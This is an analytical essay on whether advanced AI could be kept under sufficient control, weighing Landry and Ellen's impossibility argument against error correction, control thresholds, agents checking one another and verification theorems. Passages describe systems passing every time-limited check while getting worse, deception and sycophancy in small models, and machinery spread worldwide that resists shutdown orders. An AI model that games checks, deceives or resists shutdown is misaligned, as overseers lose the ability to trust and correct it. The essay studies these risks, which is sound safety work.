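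Ellen answered that an AGI learns from an environment more complex than itself, which alters the AGI's outputs and feeds them back as inputs, and asked whether Garrabrant had taken that into account. The critic gave up soon afterwards, so the exchange settled little. Ellen's question is fair, because the guarantees of logical induction hold only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long the inductor takes to become reliable, and they concern logical facts rather than rivers or supply chains. But logical induction is still a counterexample to the idea that a system can know nothing about a successor it cannot simulate, which is all the critic needed.

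Proof also has limits when a system must verify a successor that reasons as it does. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that an equally powerful successor will never derive a contradiction. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore accepts approximate trust over a limited period. This allows self-improvement but does not provide the permanent guarantee that Landry demands.

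### Copying errors and undetected faults

A system might instead stay safe by preserving the parts that matter. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that digital systems resist mutation far better than living things, because they can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes. Suppose a program of a trillion bits exists in nine copies, and each bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping each day. Each day, a majority vote corrects any copies that differ. A bit is permanently corrupted only if at least five of its nine copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸. Over a thousand years, the chance of any lasting error in the whole program is about one in 20 billion.

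Ellen accepts that redundancy works for bits but denies that it works at higher levels. Checksums catch damaged data packets but miss a malicious program whose bits arrive intact, so engineers add virus signatures. A neural network may learn a harmful response from data that no virus scanner would flag. Each level needs a new definition of "error", and Ellen asks what correcting one would mean for a network of servers or an ecosystem of machines. Landry argues that any alignment method must, like error correction, compare what happens with a reference and correct the difference, so limits on error correction also limit alignment.

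Error correction needs a correct reference, which is hard to find for a system that modifies itself. Nine copies of a program can outvote a flipped bit because the original is correct by definition. When a system learns, its code is supposed to differ from the original, and somebody has to judge which differences are harmful. Shulman accepted that error correction doesn't cover every change that could come from learning, but said it lets the same programs survive for eons and evaluate later changes. That answers Ellen's objection that a system can't both adapt and keep matching its original code, since a fixed evaluator can check the parts that learn. But copying the evaluator perfectly doesn't improve its judgement, so every copy will miss the same faults.

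Ellen also claims that correction makes this worse over time, because removing the faults it can detect leaves the undetectable ones to spread. Suppose 100 of 1,000 variants of some component are harmful and a filter catches 90 of them. The harmful share falls from 10% to about 1.1%. It stays there if the ten survivors reproduce no faster than the harmless variants, but if they grow 10% faster per generation, they make up half the population after about 47 generations. So filtering alone doesn't produce Ellen's result. The undetected faults must also reproduce faster than the harmless variants, and nobody has measured whether they would.

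A system can, in theory, pass every check while getting worse. Moser and colleagues proved this by constructing a chain of updates in which each one raises the score on a time-limited test but lowers the true score. For instance, a series of versions could all pass a one-hour test if each did a little more useful work in the first hour and a little more damage in the second. The proof doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such a chain.

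The best recent evidence that correction can improve is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), an Anthropic study in which Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents do alignment research on small open models. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This counts against the idea that correction must fall behind as AI becomes more capable, since people can use more capable AI for correction too.

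However, people had already defined all ten failures and could score them, and the models were small and did not maintain their own hardware. Success on those scores is compatible with Ellen's claim and with its opposite. To find out which is right, researchers would have to leave some harms out of the agents' scores and check afterwards whether those harms had become more or less common. Even then, they could check only for harms somebody had thought to measure.

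## Whether the control available falls short of the control needed

In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Landry accepts that control procedures handle most kinds of problems most of the time, and that adding intelligence usually improves them. He denies that they will work well enough every time, in every circumstance. But premise 4 requires a much stronger claim, because a controller that fails occasionally can still keep everybody alive. Landry has to show that control over some lethal effect would fail by a wide enough margin, and for long enough, to push conditions outside safe bounds.

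Yampolskiy leaves the same gap when he concludes that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled", since partial control might be enough. Ellen's test is the right one because it asks whether the control possible is at least as great as the control necessary. In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo claims as the fifth of nine steps that it is not, but leaves out the proof as beyond the scope of the post. Commenters agreed that this step was the crux, and one asked for a link to the proof. The reply was a long request for patience with an unfamiliar argument and did not provide the proof.

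*Limits to Control* comes closest to defining insufficient control. It treats control as insufficient if some of the states that the machinery explores are both unsafe and beyond at least one fundamental limit. Showing that control is insufficient therefore requires showing that an AGI would reach such a state, as well as listing the limits.

### A threshold for sufficient control

A small model, meant only as an illustration, makes the comparison concrete. Let e be the size of some harmful error, such as the excess of a pollutant. In each cycle the controller removes a fraction k of the error, the remainder grows by a factor a, and the system adds a new disturbance d:

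next error = a(1 − k)e + d

If a is 1.5 and k is 0.5, three quarters of the error carries over each cycle, and the total settles at 4d. If k is only 0.2, the old error grows by 20% per cycle and the total rises without limit. The total stays bounded only if k is greater than 1 − 1/a, which here is one third. A controller that corrects 40% of the error each cycle therefore holds the total at 10d, even though it leaves most of the error uncorrected, and people are safe if they can tolerate a total that large.

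Epidemiologists use the same formula. If each case of smallpox infects five other people, vaccinators can stop the disease by making just over 80% of the population immune, because 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. They had eradicated smallpox by 1980 without having to vaccinate everyone.

Control theory sets a similar threshold for information. Under the data-rate theorem, which several groups proved around 2000, a controller can stabilise a quantity that grows by a factor a per cycle only if it receives more than log₂ a bits about that quantity per cycle. For a = 1.5 this is about 0.585 bits. Uncertainty about the quantity grows by half each cycle, while one bit of measurement can at best halve it. A million such independent quantities would need about 585,000 bits per cycle, or 73 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph. A planetary controller is therefore unlikely to lack raw information. But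 the theorem assumes that the controller already knows which quantities to measure and how they respond.

Landry has a better case when nobody is measuring the quantity, so that k is zero. The error then still levels off if a is below 1, but if a is 1.5, it grows a thousandfold in about 17 cycles. Since people need many conditions to hold at once to survive, one such runaway error could be enough to kill them. Premise 4 would follow if an AGI were certain to produce at least one effect that is lethal, amplifies itself and goes uncorrected until it is too late. An AGI could well produce such an effect, but Landry has not shown that it is certain to.

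Petillo asks whether the world is more like a gas, in which the motions of the molecules average out to a predictable pressure, or like three bodies orbiting one another, whose paths are chaotic. Control is possible even in the three-body case, as it was with the vibrating metal ribbon. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable orbit under the pull of the Sun and the Earth, and engineers keep it in that orbit by firing its thrusters briefly every few weeks.

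The growth factor a is also partly a choice. A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* pointed out that a system can operate at a less challenging level than it could manage and spend the spare resources on safety. In the model, if a is lowered from 1.5 to 1.2, even the weak controller with k = 0.2 is sufficient, and the error settles at 25d. Landry would expect competition to push a back up.

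Self-modification can change both numbers. Better monitoring raises k, but Ellen argues that adding components increases their possible interactions so quickly that the controllable share shrinks. Twenty components with two states each have about a million joint states. If engineers isolate them in ten pairs, a controller has only four states to check per pair, or 40 in total. Real machinery would fall somewhere between these two cases, and neither side has measured where.

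*GenCtrl* (2026) shows how control might be measured on a small scale. It treats a generative model as a black box and estimates, with statistical guarantees, which outputs a user can steer the model to produce. Controllability was fragile and depended heavily on the model, the task and the starting prompt. This is a good reason not to assume control, though control does succeed in some cases. The method measures a model's outputs rather than their effects on the planet.

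### How risk adds up over time

With a constant 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 37%. If the yearly chance instead falls by 1% of its value each year, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 90%.

Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe declines more slowly, from 0.1% in the first year to one half of 0.1% in the second, one third of 0.1% in the third, and so on. Catastrophe is then certain given infinite time, yet the chance of getting through the first billion years is about 98%. A proof that catastrophe is certain eventually could therefore be correct but have no practical importance. A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* suspected this of Landry's proofs. Petillo replied that the arguments do not assume infinite time, or timescales too long to matter. If so, they need to include the rate at which the risk accumulates.

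Landry gives a reason to doubt that the risk would fall. In other branches of engineering, he says, learning made things easier to control, but an AGI is itself learning, so nobody can ever assume that the number of relevant unknown factors will decrease. He may be right about that, but it doesn't follow that the number can't decrease, or that the unknown factors will be lethal.

In a related thought experiment, a "perpetual learning machine" keeps modifying itself in response to the world. If only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of modifications are safe, a machine that chose among them at random would probably enter an unsafe one eventually. But nearly all strings of 1,000 letters are gibberish, and people easily write 1,000-letter passages because they don't choose letters at random.

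The comparison with perpetual motion, which Yampolskiy also drew in 2024, has a further weakness. A perpetual motion machine must run without outside energy, but a controller can draw on new energy and measurements. A refrigerator, for example, stays cold for as long as someone powers and repairs it.

Living things have preserved some functions through immense numbers of copies, so constant modification does not have to destroy everything. Histone H4, a protein that packages DNA, differs between cows and peas at only two of its 102 positions, although their lineages separated more than a billion years ago. Natural selection preserved the protein because cells with a faulty version tended to die. Landry and Ellen can still ask what would similarly eliminate machinery that had stopped protecting people.

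### Factories that need living workers

A critic asked Ellen why failures should build up and become lethal. Semiconductor factories are highly automated, but their failures don't build up and kill everyone inside, because people and machines notice and correct errors.

Ellen replied that correction keeps the chips working, but the factory's need for people helps keep the workers alive. A factory can replace one injured worker, but if it harms too many, people will refuse to work there. It also needs builders, miners, and workers at power companies and suppliers across much of the world economy to stay alive. Factories that were too dangerous to people could not have lasted. Self-sufficient machinery would not have this constraint, so only deliberate control would be left to keep people safe.

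This is a good answer to the analogy, but it doesn't show that deliberate control would be too weak on its own. In the model, losing the workers' influence lowers k. The error still settles if k falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but it keeps growing if k falls to 0.3. Ellen doesn't estimate how much of the total control comes from dependence on living people.

Companies have sometimes harmed the people they depend on. Oil companies sold leaded petrol for decades from the 1920s, although lead poisoned their workers and customers. Measurement and law, both forms of deliberate control, eventually ended its use in cars. This took until 2021 worldwide, so the example offers only limited reassurance about how fast such control works.

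### Splitting the machinery into agents that check one another

The critic who had cited logical induction proposed a way to keep the accumulated risk low. If any one agent has a small yearly chance of going rogue, an AGI could split into several agents that fail more or less independently. Each would control a share of the resources, so the others could defeat any that went rogue.

Suppose five agents each have a 0.1% chance of failing in any year, and the group loses control only if at least three fail in the same year. If fewer fail, the group replaces them before the next year. The risk of losing control over 1,000 years is then about one in 100,000, compared with 63% for a single agent. But a shared flaw with a 0.01% yearly chance of disabling all five raises the total risk to about 9.5%. If the chance of that flaw fell by 1% of its value each year, the total risk would level off at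 about 1%.

Ellen's main objections concerned independence. Parts of a machine network may lack the stable physical boundaries that people have, and if one part hijacks another, both fail together. Ellen also doubted that the other parts could always contain one that gained an advantage. Separate hardware and networks would help, provided nothing connected them later. The critic compared the arrangement to a democracy, where no single mad citizen can wreck the country. Ellen answered that citizens have similar needs, whereas machines do not share people's needs and might keep good order among themselves while harming people.

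A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* asked whether a well-meaning AI would shut itself down once it worked out that it could not stay safe, like a villager who learns that he is turning into a werewolf. This would limit the accumulated risk, because a system that runs for 30 years doesn't have to be safe for 1,000. Landry objected that this scenario assumes an AI that was initially aligned and had no competing goals. Another reply said that shutting down in a laboratory might require little more than persuading the operators, but once the machinery has spread around the world, a shutdown order could favour whichever components were hardest to switch off.

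### Practical difficulty and logical impossibility

A commenter on *The Control Problem* accepted that the physical needs of machines would put pressure on the environment, but saw no reason why this pressure must defeat every attempt to resist it. The commenter held that some minds in some worlds could manage the problem and others could not, and asked what about our world makes the problem unmanageable for every possible mind.

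Ellen concludes that control cannot keep up with evolutionary selection because of a "fundamental inequality". Selection acts on any physical effect that helps the machinery persist, which is a much larger set than the effects a control loop can sense, process and influence. Another reader thought Ellen had asserted this more than proven it.

The relative size of the two sets does not determine whether the available control is enough. Smallpox could mutate in far more ways than vaccinators could track, but they eradicated it by pushing transmission below the level needed to sustain it. Bacteria, however, have evolved resistance to every major class of antibiotic. Ellen's inequality holds in both cases, so we cannot use it to predict which of them AGI would resemble.

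Ellen also put the burden on critics to show that the forces of selection would be simple enough for the machinery to model. That is a fair demand to make of a company that wants to build AGI, but it doesn't support a claim of impossibility, because the burden of proof for that claim lies with whoever makes it.

The commenter concluded that Ellen's considerations are at best arguments for practical unsolvability, which would make building AI unwise and hubristic. Ellen replied that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development. On policy this seems right, since people don't need a theorem to refuse to board an airliner that crashes once in every ten flights. But a practical claim depends on failure rates and can weaken as tools improve, whereas a fundamental limit is supposed to hold whatever engineers do.

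### The hashiness model

Landry developed a simpler version of the argument in conversations with Anders Sandberg. Sandberg summarises its thesis as the claim that the resources and force needed to guarantee a desired behaviour become unattainable as that behaviour becomes more complex and abstract. To study this, he proposes using simple mathematical functions to represent the AGI and the system that aligns it. The functions take strings of 0s and 1s and vary in circuit complexity (how many elementary logic operations they need) and "hashiness" (how thoroughly they mix their inputs). He aims to find out when a yes-or-no test can keep the function representing the AGI producing the desired output.

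Two functions show the difference that hashiness makes. Each takes a 256-bit input, and its output counts as safe if the first bit is 0:

- The first function returns its input unchanged. The safe inputs form one block, and a checker can identify them by reading a single bit.
- The second returns the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard cryptographic scrambling. About half of its outputs should be safe too, but the safe inputs lie scattered among the unsafe ones. Flipping any input bit has about an even chance of changing the verdict, and nobody knows a method of predicting it that is much faster than computing the hash.

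A function can be sensitive to small changes and still be easy to predict. For example, a function that outputs whether its input contains an odd number of 1s changes its output whenever a single bit flips, but anyone can predict it by counting the 1s.

Ellen asks how large the lethal share of the machinery's possible output sequences is, how finely it is mixed with the harmless share, and whether a controller that must be simpler than the machinery can tell the two apart. A theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives some support to the worry that it cannot. The theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes something. If one model is simpler than another by more than a fixed constant, the two must differ on at least one input. Otherwise the simpler model's shortest program would also compute the more complex model, which contradicts the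 difference in their complexity.

But they might differ only on a harmless input, and a controller only needs to predict safety. For example, a function might return the first bit of its input followed by 1,000 scrambled bits. If safety depends only on the first bit, the controller can ignore the rest. It can even control the hash function by computing each output privately and discarding the unsafe ones, which takes about two attempts per safe output. This method fails for an AGI when the output is an effect on the planet that nobody can test in advance.

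The physical world contains both kinds of function. Warming a room by a tenth of a degree hardly changes anyone's chance of survival. Sodium acetate flavours crisps, but replacing one of its hydrogen atoms with fluorine produces sodium fluoroacetate, a deadly poison. Somebody would have to show two things for the model to support premise 4: that the lethal actions available to an AGI are scattered like the outputs of a hash, and that the AGI could not keep to actions it knows to be safe.

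### Landry's "proof" and the missing theorem

Landry has written that people can already know with complete certainty that aligning AGI is impossible. One reader who looked through some of his essays thought the entire scientific community would probably consider them crankery. The reader acknowledged that this might reflect a blind spot among scientists and suggested clearer explanations as the next step.

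The critic who raised the factory example objected to the word "proof". He said that to understand Landry to his own satisfaction, he would have to read Landry's 517-page book *An Immanent Metaphysics*, which uses words such as "proof", "theorem" and "axiom" in nonstandard senses. Ellen denied ever claiming a mathematical proof, and said that Landry had reasoned in his own formal notation and that the group now writes "formal reasoning" instead of "proof". Ellen added that software verification and analytic philosophy also contain proofs outside ordinary mathematical notation. That is true, but software verification follows public rules that a machine can check, and outsiders have no comparable way to check Landry's notation.

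Supporters also compare the argument with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which needed a new method of proof. But Gödel published the steps of his proof, and John von Neumann derived a major consequence within three months of hearing the first result.

Ellen's comparison with the CAP theorem is more useful. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that a database spread over several machines cannot guarantee both consistent answers and constant availability when the network between them fails. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a version of this in 2002, after defining each term precisely. Engineers then had to choose which guarantee to weaken. Ellen hopes for a similar theorem about AGI, which would mean that people must choose between autonomous machinery and their own safety.

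Explaining the hashiness model to Sandberg took eight hours of conversation. The group's call for volunteers promised at least one draft paper by the following April. The critic did not expect a paper by Landry and Sandberg to be crankery, but predicted that it would prove something like Rice's theorem or the good regulator theorem, with premises too strong to tell us much about AI.

In June 2025 Landry, Sandberg and Yampolskiy were among the researchers invited to a three-day meeting at the University of Louisville. The announcement, *Limits to Control Workshop*, treats the possibility of keeping enough control over AI as a hypothesis to investigate. Sandberg planned a talk on theoretical limits titled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" The reading list included a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron. As of early December 2026, neither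 that paper nor any theorem comparing the control possible with the control needed for AGI in Landry's sense appeared to be public.

A recent result on a related problem fits the critic's prediction rather well. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that if systems can be arbitrarily complex, no fixed verifier can certify every safe system without also approving an unsafe one. This holds however much computing power the verifier has. Like Rice's theorem, the result does not rule out proofs about particular systems, which Hasan recommends.
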